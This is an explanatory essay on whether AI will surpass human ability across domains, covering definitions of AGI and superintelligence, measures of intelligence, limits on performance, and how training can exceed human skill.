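# Will AI exceed human ability across domains, or stay disruptive but below it?

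## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do what people do by thought or skill. In late 2026, the strongest systems prove famous theorems but still fail at much ordinary paid work. Some researchers expect these failures to disappear over time, until AI outperforms people at nearly everything. Others expect this mix of strengths and failures to last, with AI changing work and society a great deal but never surpassing people across all domains.

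This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about definitions. Two people can agree on everything AI will be able to do in 2035 and still give opposite answers, because one compares it with an average adult and the other with a research institute.

### How current models are made

These systems are mostly large neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths ("weights") change during training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts. With text, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes it, the model receives a passage whose last word is missing and has to supply it. Training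 corrects the weights slightly after each error. Developers then refine the resulting "base model", partly by showing it chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The scores can come from people's preferences or, on checkable tasks such as mathematics or code with good tests, from a program. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Google DeepMind, reports that over the past year these later stages have begun to use more computation than pretraining.

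A finished model can also use extra computation when it is run. "Reasoning" models do this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps most in mathematics, coding and science. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a store of notes, and to software that lets it plan and act over many steps with little supervision. The model's weights normally stay fixed, so an agent that works at a company for a month can keep notes but does not learn the job as a new employee would. Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that current methods, as they stand, will not reach human-level general ability. The missing pieces they list include continual learning, much larger working memory and more robust decisions in interactive settings. They class these as extensions of current methods, so the agreement is little evidence about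 whether the broader research programme will succeed.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, those that need thought but no physical skill. They add that current models are already superhuman at many things but lack breadth, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many things too.

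Other writers use different standards for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores systems on ten areas of cognition drawn from psychological theory. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which has since been superseded, scored 57%. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) finds several meanings in use, from average human performance to autonomous work at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks. So a claim that AGI has arrived, or that it is decades away, means little unless the speaker says which standard they are using.

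Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The system must reliably outperform, on virtually all tasks, groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem. It should also be perhaps ten or more times faster. Programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the best players at the board game Go, do not qualify because they excel in only one domain. The imagined experts have only the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010, because with better tools they could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer.

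These two definitions are far apart. A system could beat every living scientist in that scientist's own specialty and still fall short of superintelligence in this sense, though most people would say it had exceeded human ability. Genewein and colleagues also place a system that only equals experts across a broad range of tasks somewhere between AGI and ASI, and they don't divide that range further.

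### Transformative AI

A different approach is to define advanced AI by its consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was explaining the priorities of a grant-making organisation, Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how many people a development might affect and how deeply. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed version offers three ways to qualify:

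- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- They could do the work behind most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, as of 2016, at a cost similar to that of human workers.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver.

Only the route through jobs looks much like AGI. Karnofsky deliberately did not require human-level cognition, arguing that the impact might come from a fairly small number of domains. An AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technology enormously while lacking many abilities that every adult has. A large effect could also come sooner than human-level cognition, since there are more ways to achieve it than to reproduce most of what a human brain does.

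The term still caused confusion. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Consultants, meanwhile, were describing quite modest changes in banking as transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clarify the term by drawing on the history of technology. They argue that all transformative changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. They distinguish three levels of transformative change by how many parts of life it affects and how extreme it is.

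| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same breadth, with a radical shift in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

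Karnofsky's definition matches only the bottom row. In ordinary usage, "transformative AI" also covers the middle row, and the two differ greatly. Electricity changed nearly everything about daily life but, on this account, did not alter long-run trends in human welfare as the industrial revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could plausibly reach even the radical level without fully human-level intelligence, perhaps through many separate services that together replace most current jobs. They also concede that there is no clear historical case of a single technology doing this alone. Clusters of technologies did it, and AI may be better understood as a cluster. Their levels describe potential, since nobody can be sure in advance that a change will prove irreversible. The term is therefore useful for planning but works poorly as a testable milestone.

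### Height, breadth and effects

People arguing about whether AI will "exceed humans" usually conflate three questions: how good AI can get at a given task, how many tasks it can do, and how large its effects are.

The "Levels of AGI" scheme, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, rates performance and generality separately. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each grade can apply to a narrow system or a general one. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, counts as a narrow virtuoso. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, rates the scheme highly for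 making generality an explicit axis. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the choice between "narrow" and "general" is too crude. Their alternative, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), has five degrees of generality, the highest of which is a system that can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

Neither axis measures effects. Three invented cases show how far the answers can diverge.

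A program that designed battery materials better than any chemist but could do nothing else would have superhuman ability in an extremely narrow domain. If those materials made storing electricity cheap, they might still reshape energy, transport and the politics of oil.

A hypothetical AI office assistant might perform almost every desk task about as well as a middling employee and cost a few cents an hour. It would not outperform any expert, but it could still affect wages more than the battery program would.

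Finally, a system could surpass the best experts in every field but need a power station to answer one question, and the law could bar its owners from using it outside a single laboratory. It would exceed people by any measure of height and breadth, but would have very little effect for now.

The cases are extreme, and in practice the three quantities tend to rise together. But evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. A proof of a famous theorem by an AI system is evidence of height. A survey of how many firms use AI is evidence of effects, but it doesn't show whether the systems are better than the people they assist.

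### Four possible outcomes

If the height and breadth of AI ability can vary separately, "exceeds people" and "stays below them" don't describe every possibility. Four outcomes cover most of what informed people expect.

- **Superhuman at virtually everything.** Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, attributes a "superintelligence perspective" to many people who work on AI and AI safety; strictly it concerns cognitive tasks, but physical skill would presumably follow from the burst of technological progress they predict.
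- **Superhuman at all cognitive tasks but not physical ones.** Genewein and colleagues come nearest to this, since they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence and leave robotics out of their analysis, though they do not argue that robots will lag.
- **Lastingly uneven.** Sceptics who accept that progress is rapid, among whom Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", generally expect something slower and patchier than superintelligence.
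- **Below expert level at most tasks.** This was the natural forecast for critics who called language models "stochastic parrots" or expected their underlying method to hit a wall.

The proofs of 2026 have discredited much of the reasoning behind that last forecast. The outcome is still possible, because a system can outdo mathematicians and remain worse than experts at most other jobs.

Lasting unevenness is harder to assess, because everyone agrees that AI is uneven now. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call this "jaggedness", meaning strong performance on many difficult tasks alongside failure on others that most people find simple. They describe it as a structural property of current architectures and scaling methods. If so, it could persist as long as those methods do, although a structural weakness can still shrink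 until it no longer matters. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, found that people with fundamentally different views of the long run largely agreed about the near term, including that AI would keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Present unevenness therefore doesn't distinguish the camps. The main question is whether AI's weak areas will improve along with its strong ones, and how quickly.

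### Compared with whom?

All four outcomes depend on a human standard, and people differ enormously. A comparison with humans becomes meaningful once someone specifies the people, the tasks and the equipment, though different choices can change the result. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes too far for practical purposes when it concludes that "human-level" cannot define anything, since there is no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way to combine them and no fixed allowance of education or tools.

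The measure of unevenness that Morris and colleagues propose is a good illustration. For each task they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Each score is capped at, for example, 3 standard deviations above or below the human average. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these scores across tasks, so a model that beats people by the same margin on every task has an index of zero. In the worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did better on both tasks and more evenly, scoring 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, for an index of 0.91.

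But the mathematics baseline came from experts and the puzzle baseline from people in general. Against ordinary adults, most of whom would solve few of the contest problems, the older model's mathematics score would probably hit the cap of 3, and its index would rise to about 2 without any change in the model.

The same problem affects definitions of AGI. Genewein and colleagues equate their median human level with the "competent" grade of the DeepMind scheme, but that grade refers to the median *skilled* adult. The two levels are close for everyday reasoning but far apart for tax law or organic chemistry. The median adult can hardly do such work at all, so a system could reach the median adult's level and still be useless to a professional.

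At the higher end, the standard for human ability could be either the best individual or an organisation. Companies and research fields accomplish things that no single member could, so an AI that surpasses every individual engineer may still fall short of an aircraft manufacturer. Comparing an AI system with an organisation is fair because the system may also consist of many copies working in parallel.

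The remaining comparison is with people who use AI themselves, a standard that changes as the technology does. An employer deciding whether to keep a lawyer cares less about whether a model outperforms the lawyer than about whether the two together outperform the model alone. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as the point where adding a large group of people to the system no longer improves its results. They decide against it, partly because people using ever better AI might keep contributing even after AI is far beyond human ability. They also think the definition could mislead, because even if people could add no further thinking, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

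## Why human ability might not be a ceiling

Whichever group of people serves as the standard, human ability is a ceiling for AI only if something stops progress near that level. The usual argument that nothing will has four steps:

1. The brain is a physical system, and human thought is something it does.
2. Evolution built the brain under limits on size, energy and birth.
3. Machines do not share those limits.
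4. So progress in machines has no reason to stop at human level.

### From brains to machines

People are proof that a physical system can have human-level ability. Extending this conclusion to digital computers requires the further assumption that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process. Genewein and colleagues call this assumption widely accepted but not undisputed, since Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce.

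Chaos, the rapid growth of tiny differences into large ones, is a more practical difficulty. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that single neurons can behave chaotically, so a faithful model of a brain might have to follow individual proteins or even atoms. That would make a brain extremely hard to copy. But a machine can match a human ability without copying the brain, as chess programs have done.

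The human brain evolved under physical limits. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, although researchers dispute how much this limited brain size. A design can still be very good despite such limits. Vision and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people may be closer to the best possible performance in them than in algebra.

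Machines escape these limits most clearly in speed and total power.

| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second | A processor runs through a few billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Power | About 20 watts | Roughly 1,000 watts for a high-end AI chip, and a gigawatt for a very large data centre |

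Computer components perform basic operations about ten million times faster than neurons and send signals more than a million times faster. But these figures compare single components, and a neuron with thousands of connections does much more than a transistor. The brain also has some 86 billion neurons working at once. A language model needs billions of arithmetic operations for each word, so it writes perhaps tens or hundreds of times faster than a person.

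The brain is far more energy-efficient than machines for what it achieves. Machines have the advantage in total power only because their owners can keep adding more, without being limited by the size of a skull. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains.

The limits that shaped the brain apply to machines at different points, so it would be a coincidence if machines and people ended up equally able. But this doesn't establish whether present methods will surpass people, or when. A method could stall near human level for reasons unrelated to physics, such as having nothing better than people to learn from.

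### What digital systems gain

Digital systems have six advantages that grow with more or better hardware, according to Genewein and colleagues. Three of them can make a single system more capable. A model can read several books in seconds, think faster or explore more possibilities in parallel, and have a far larger working memory than a person. A lawyer who could hold ten thousand pages of evidence in mind would notice contradictions that colleagues missed.

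Developers can copy a model along with everything it has learned, which nobody can do with a trained surgeon. A thousand copies can do a thousand jobs at once, but none of them is cleverer than the original. Copying helps with a single hard problem mainly when the copies can divide the work, or when answers are easy to check, so that one success in a thousand attempts is enough.

Sharing experience requires copies, but it can also make each copy more capable. If a thousand copies work in different hospitals and pool what they learn, every copy can benefit from cases it never saw. Copies of the same model can do this by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights. The last advantage, being able to move between machines, raises ability only indirectly, by letting a system switch to a better computer.

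*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A "speed" superintelligence is like a faster person, a "collective" one is like a group of people, and a "quality" one can do things people cannot do at all. Faster hardware and copying lead fairly directly to the first two, but the third probably also needs better methods of thinking.

Some human limits may even be useful. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people communicate so slowly that they have to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. Machines with fast input and output might never need to form such models. Models trained on human data seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

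### A scale with no mark at human level

The idea that human-level ability is nothing special can also be expressed mathematically. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An "agent" takes actions, and after each one the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, always guessing "one" wins half the rounds, while guessing at random wins a third.

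The Legg-Hutter score adds up an agent's results over every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more, and one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

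An agent that acts at random scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because it excels in one complex environment but fails in trivial ones. Even a crude program that records which actions have brought reward would beat it. The highest score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter aren't sure where people would rank. They suspect that the brain, which is quite specialised for human senses, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

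The scale therefore runs from random behaviour to AIXI without a special point at human level. This helps illustrate the claim that human ability is not a ceiling, but it is poor evidence for it. A ruler has no special mark at the height of the tallest person, yet people don't grow to three metres. The formula defines scores above human level but doesn't show that anyone can build a machine that achieves them.

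No one can calculate the score either, because no program can compute K(μ) in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. AIXI is also uncomputable, and Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence. So we can't use the scale to work out how far intelligence could rise above the human level, or how much computation that would take.

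The choice of weights is a more serious problem. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or "reference machine". Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine can overturn the ranking, although Legg and Hutter regard the effect as minor because the change adds at most a fixed number of bits. For any computable strategy, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives heavy weight to an environment where any departure from that strategy means zero reward for ever. The strategy then scores close to the maximum, and a similar construction can make AIXI score poorly. These machines are contrived, but there is no agreed rule for excluding them.

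*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, but the few simpler ones determine nearly the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many settings, but rejects the preference for simplicity as a basis for the formula.

If a machine does at least as well as people in every environment, its overall score is at least as high however the environments are weighted. The weights can change which scores higher only when the machine does better in some environments and people do better in others. "Better than people at every task we care about" is therefore a clear claim without any formula, while "more intelligent overall" depends on which tasks count most.

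### Google DeepMind's assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), makes a less abstract case. It assumes that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI will not stop improving at a task once it equals the most capable person, and supports this with three claims.

**AI already outperforms the best people at several tasks.** Examples include chess, Go and predicting protein shapes. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the human record is 2882, set by Magnus Carlsen. That gap implies that the program would take about 98.8% of the points, although programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents. These tasks all have clear rules or answers, so they are a sample that favours AI.

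**AI systems are becoming more general.** In 2024, OpenAI's o1 reached the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming questions and surpassed PhD-level accuracy on a science test. AI has gone much further since. As an example, Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This trend makes it harder to dismiss superhuman chess as a quirk of narrow programs, but the trend might not extend to some kinds of work.

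**There is no known reason why progress would stop at human level.** Shah and colleagues looked for a principled argument that it would and didn't find one, though they call their evidence "somewhat anecdotal". They add that many superhuman systems work quite differently from people, so human methods need not set the limit.

This is enough for a safety plan, which has to prepare for serious possibilities, but not for a forecast. Shah and colleagues also argue that, even without better thinking, automating human abilities and running them faster and on a much larger scale could produce results qualitatively beyond what people achieve.

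### Crossing the human range in games

The research group AI Impacts (2020) collected estimates of how long AI took to approach the best human performance in several games and in one test of image recognition.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
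| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet image classification | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The dates are less exact than they look. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts from 1957, when a program was rated around 800, but that rating comes from a diagram whose source the group couldn't find. It counts to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, rather than to 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. The time taken also depends on the starting level. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* begins with a program rated 1631 in 1984, slightly better than an average player, and finds that programs passed the top humans by 2005. So the climb from average player to champion took less than half of the 50 years.

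AI kept improving at chess and Go after passing the best human players. Chess programs gained more than 600 rating points between 2006 and 2020, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Go player in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that by October, a new version trained only by playing itself could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

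Chess programs nevertheless took decades to go from beating beginners to beating champions. That history is a poor guide to modern systems, which use far more computation, but it is evidence against the idea that machines always move easily from the level of a weak human to that of the best.

Human champions may not have reached the limit of human ability. AI Impacts thinks Carlsen's record rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs to learn from. Karlsson describes a similar change in Go, where players became more inventive once they could study the choices of Leela Zero, an open-source program. The best human play had been limited partly by which ideas people had thought to try.

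### Is there a single thing to exceed?

Talk of a "level of intelligence" assumes that thinking in general can be measured the way a chess rating measures skill at chess. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) argues that nobody has justified that assumption. Drawing on the psychologist Joel Michell, Brock says that a true quantity must have amounts that add up, as lengths do. An IQ score only shows where a person stands relative to a reference group, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ scores to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

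A serious reply, which Brock acknowledges, is that Charles Spearman found in 1904 that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on others. But correlated scores don't by themselves prove that an underlying quantity exists, and the pattern in children need not hold for machines.

Brock's objection is strongest against forecasts that extend a line of rising "intelligence" into the future. It barely weakens the claim that AI could surpass people, because that claim needs only a ranking on each task. The Mohs scale similarly ranks diamond as its hardest mineral because diamond scratches all the others, without measuring how much harder it is than corundum.

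In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they mistake this for generality because they can't see their own blind spots. By this reasoning, even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have so little of these that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

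If that is right, the best human result at an unnatural task like chess may be far from the best possible, which helps the case against a human ceiling. Goldfeder and colleagues object to the idea of a single system that excels at everything. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no one learning method works best for every problem, and argue that a system that spreads finite resources over more tasks has less for each.

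The theorem covers all possible problems, though, including ones with no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about have much more in common, and a general system can also use specialist programs, as an accountant uses a calculator. Specialisation may determine whether it takes one system or many to surpass people, but it doesn't prevent AI from surpassing them.

### Tasks with little room at the top

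Some limits apply to any intelligence, human or artificial. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the speed of light, the energy needed for computation, problems that no program can solve, and experiments that can't go faster than the processes they study. These limits hold AI to human level only where the best people are already close to them.

The physical limits on computation seem to be far above what the human brain does. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, far more than usual estimates of what the brain does. Shah and colleagues cite a calculation by Lloyd (2000) that physics would end the regular doubling of computer power by 2250. That leaves room for a great deal of growth, though engineering or cost could end the doubling much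 sooner.

Heninger and Johnson, however, describe two ways in which an individual task can leave little room to outperform people. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, like predicting a chaotic system. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Over 12 bounces, it grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of the disk. Measuring the ball's position ten thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than six bounces.

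But skill involves more than prediction. According to one reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, control usually means avoiding situations that demand impossible foresight. A good pinball player, for example, keeps the ball away from the disks. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* applies the same reasoning more widely, arguing that chaos would limit what a superintelligence could do but wouldn't prevent it from outsmarting people.

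People can also misjudge where a limit lies. Meteorologists have long believed that chaos restricts detailed weather forecasts to about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took forecasts for 2020 from a machine-learning model, GraphCast, and used the weather that followed to adjust each forecast's starting conditions. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Forecasters can't use this method in real time because it requires later weather data. The same adjustments also reduced errors by at most 21% in a different model, which suggests that much of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Still, starting conditions that allow much longer forecasts do exist, though nobody yet knows how to find them in time.

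Missing information is a separate obstacle. A doctor who prescribes one drug never sees how the same patient would have done on another, and a more intelligent doctor with the same records wouldn't see it either. Machine-learning researchers use the term "irreducible error" for the error that remains once a model has extracted everything useful from its data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that one team found this limit only in a simplified experiment and thought most applications were still far from it. In many jobs, improvement may stop being useful before a model reaches that limit. A voice-controlled device that already recognises all its commands, for example, gains nothing from a better model.

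The 2023 Understanding AI essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that chess misled people because its rules are simple and a program can look ahead without testing anything in the real world. Often the only way to get missing information is to try something, as when Thomas Edison had to test 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament. The essay predicts that AI will level off near human performance on many tasks once it reaches the frontier of human knowledge, just as a physics student who has read 20 textbooks gains little from another 180.

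That prediction has failed in mathematics, where AI can extend knowledge by reasoning alone. It is more plausible in fields that depend on experiments, but the need for experiments mainly limits the speed of progress. An AI that reaches the frontier can propose and interpret experiments as scientists do, and it may need fewer of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to the essay's author that a more intelligent designer could avoid some testing by choosing designs that work despite uncertainty. The essay accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks.

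For some important tasks, nobody knows how close people are to the limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will meaningfully outdo people at geopolitical forecasting or mass persuasion, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay. *AI is not normal technology* replies that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will. General arguments about intelligence can't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how predictable wars and elections are and how far words can change people's minds.

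## How training on human work can lead past human skill

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text that people wrote. People often argue from this that AI won't surpass humans. In their view, a system that learns by imitation can at best equal whoever it imitates, just as a student who perfectly copies a mediocre violinist becomes a mediocre violinist.

For one kind of imitation, the objection is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, imagine *k* experts who each choose among possible answers with certain probabilities, and a model that copies the mixture exactly:

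f(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y|x), summed over all the experts

Here x is a situation, y is an answer, and fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert *i* gives that answer. If the model copies the group perfectly, its expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's.

But developers don't have to run a model as a perfect copy, and they don't have to stop at imitation.

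### Averaging out errors

A setting called temperature controls how a model chooses among answers. Suppose a chess model gives one move a probability of 60% and another 40%. At temperature 1, it plays the first move 60% of the time, as the players it learned from did. As the temperature approaches zero, it plays the first move every time.

Zhang and colleagues show that this amounts to a majority vote among the people behind the training data. Take eleven players who each pick the better of two moves 60% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that at least six of them are right is:

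P = Σ C(11, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(11−j), summed from j = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

If eleven players are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such players, the figure rises to about 98%.

Voting only removes errors that people don't share. If all eleven players learned the same bad opening from the same book, they will vote for it. A majority vote can even do worse than any of the voters. If a trap is so tempting that each player has only a 40% chance of avoiding it, the majority avoids it about 25% of the time.

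To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on Lichess chess games, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The training data contained written lists of moves and the final results, but no boards or rules. At a temperature close to zero, the models limited to players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model limited to players below 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

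The likely reason is a lack of variety, since moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. Stronger players are limited by missing knowledge, which a vote among them can't supply. The gains also came mostly from a few positions where weak players blunder.

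This answers the simplest form of the objection, but a rating of 1500 is still well below master level. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### Combining what different people know

Training data also contains the work of people who know different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, which few people can do. They distinguish three ways a model can outperform the sources it imitates, and tested each in an invented world.

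Abreu and colleagues took the structure of a real database of facts and replaced its entities with fictional ones, so that no model could already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with limited knowledge, then wrote paragraphs about this fictional world. The researchers trained language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete facts about it.

| How the model beats its sources | What each expert knew | Result |
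|---|---|---|
| Denoising: independent errors cancel out | A random 20% of the facts, with false beliefs about the rest | Over 80% correct with 100 experts |
| Selection: the model follows whoever knows the subject | 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain subjects | Nearly perfect with enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew |
| Generalisation: the model joins facts from different experts | A single cluster of related facts | 34% correct on questions that no expert could answer, against a 20% baseline |

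Denoising worked even though each expert was wrong about 80% of the facts, because the experts held different false beliefs. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 spread their votes across various wrong answers.

Selection works even when people's errors aren't independent, provided people write more about subjects they understand. Lawyers write more about law than physicists do, but the condition probably fails for topics such as nutrition, which nearly everyone has an opinion about.

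Generalisation matters most for going past human knowledge. Suppose one expert knows which country a person was born in and another knows that country's capital. Neither can name the capital of the person's birth country. To teach models to answer such questions, Abreu and colleagues included up to 80,000 examples in the training data that a single expert could answer. Accuracy on questions that spanned two experts' knowledge rose steadily with the number of examples, but only to 34%, or 37% when the facts appeared in more varied wording. It passed 60% once the models could write down the intermediate fact before answering, which split each question into two that individual experts could answer.

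Joining two facts about imaginary countries is much simpler than research, but the scientific literature also contains many facts that nobody has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome to thick blood, while another reported that fish oil thins blood. He proposed fish oil as a treatment. A model trained on both literatures can look for such links on a scale that no person could.

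Abreu and colleagues leave out skill discovery, their term for learning abilities that no combination of the sources contains. To learn them, a model needs a source other than people.

### Learning from a checker

On checkable tasks, the task itself can do the teaching. The training loop has four steps:

1. **Propose.** The model makes many attempts at a problem.
2. **Test.** A checker, such as a program that runs code or compares a final answer with the correct one, scores each attempt.
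3. **Reinforce.** Training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.
4. **Repeat.** The improved model tries again, on the same problems or harder ones.

Human performance appears nowhere in this loop, so nothing in it stops at the human level.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, applied the loop to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without using any human games. It started from the rules and random play. Before each move, a search program explored about 800 continuations, guided by a neural network's estimates of which moves were promising and who was winning. The search usually found better moves than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to imitate the search's moves and predict the games' results, which improved the estimates guiding the next round of searches.

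After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. In a later match of 1,000 games it won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

Unlike most learners, AlphaZero had an opponent of exactly its own strength, because it played against itself. Even two very weak players produce some wins, so it always had successes to learn from, and its opponent improved at the same pace.

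Language models have no such opponent in mathematics, but pretraining has taught them to write plausible proofs and code, so they start well ahead of random play. A developer might have a model write 16 solutions to a problem whose answer is known. If three reach that answer, training raises the probability of the words in those three and lowers it for the others. A successful solution need not resemble anything a person has written. The model also produces its own practice material this way, which is useful if human text runs short.

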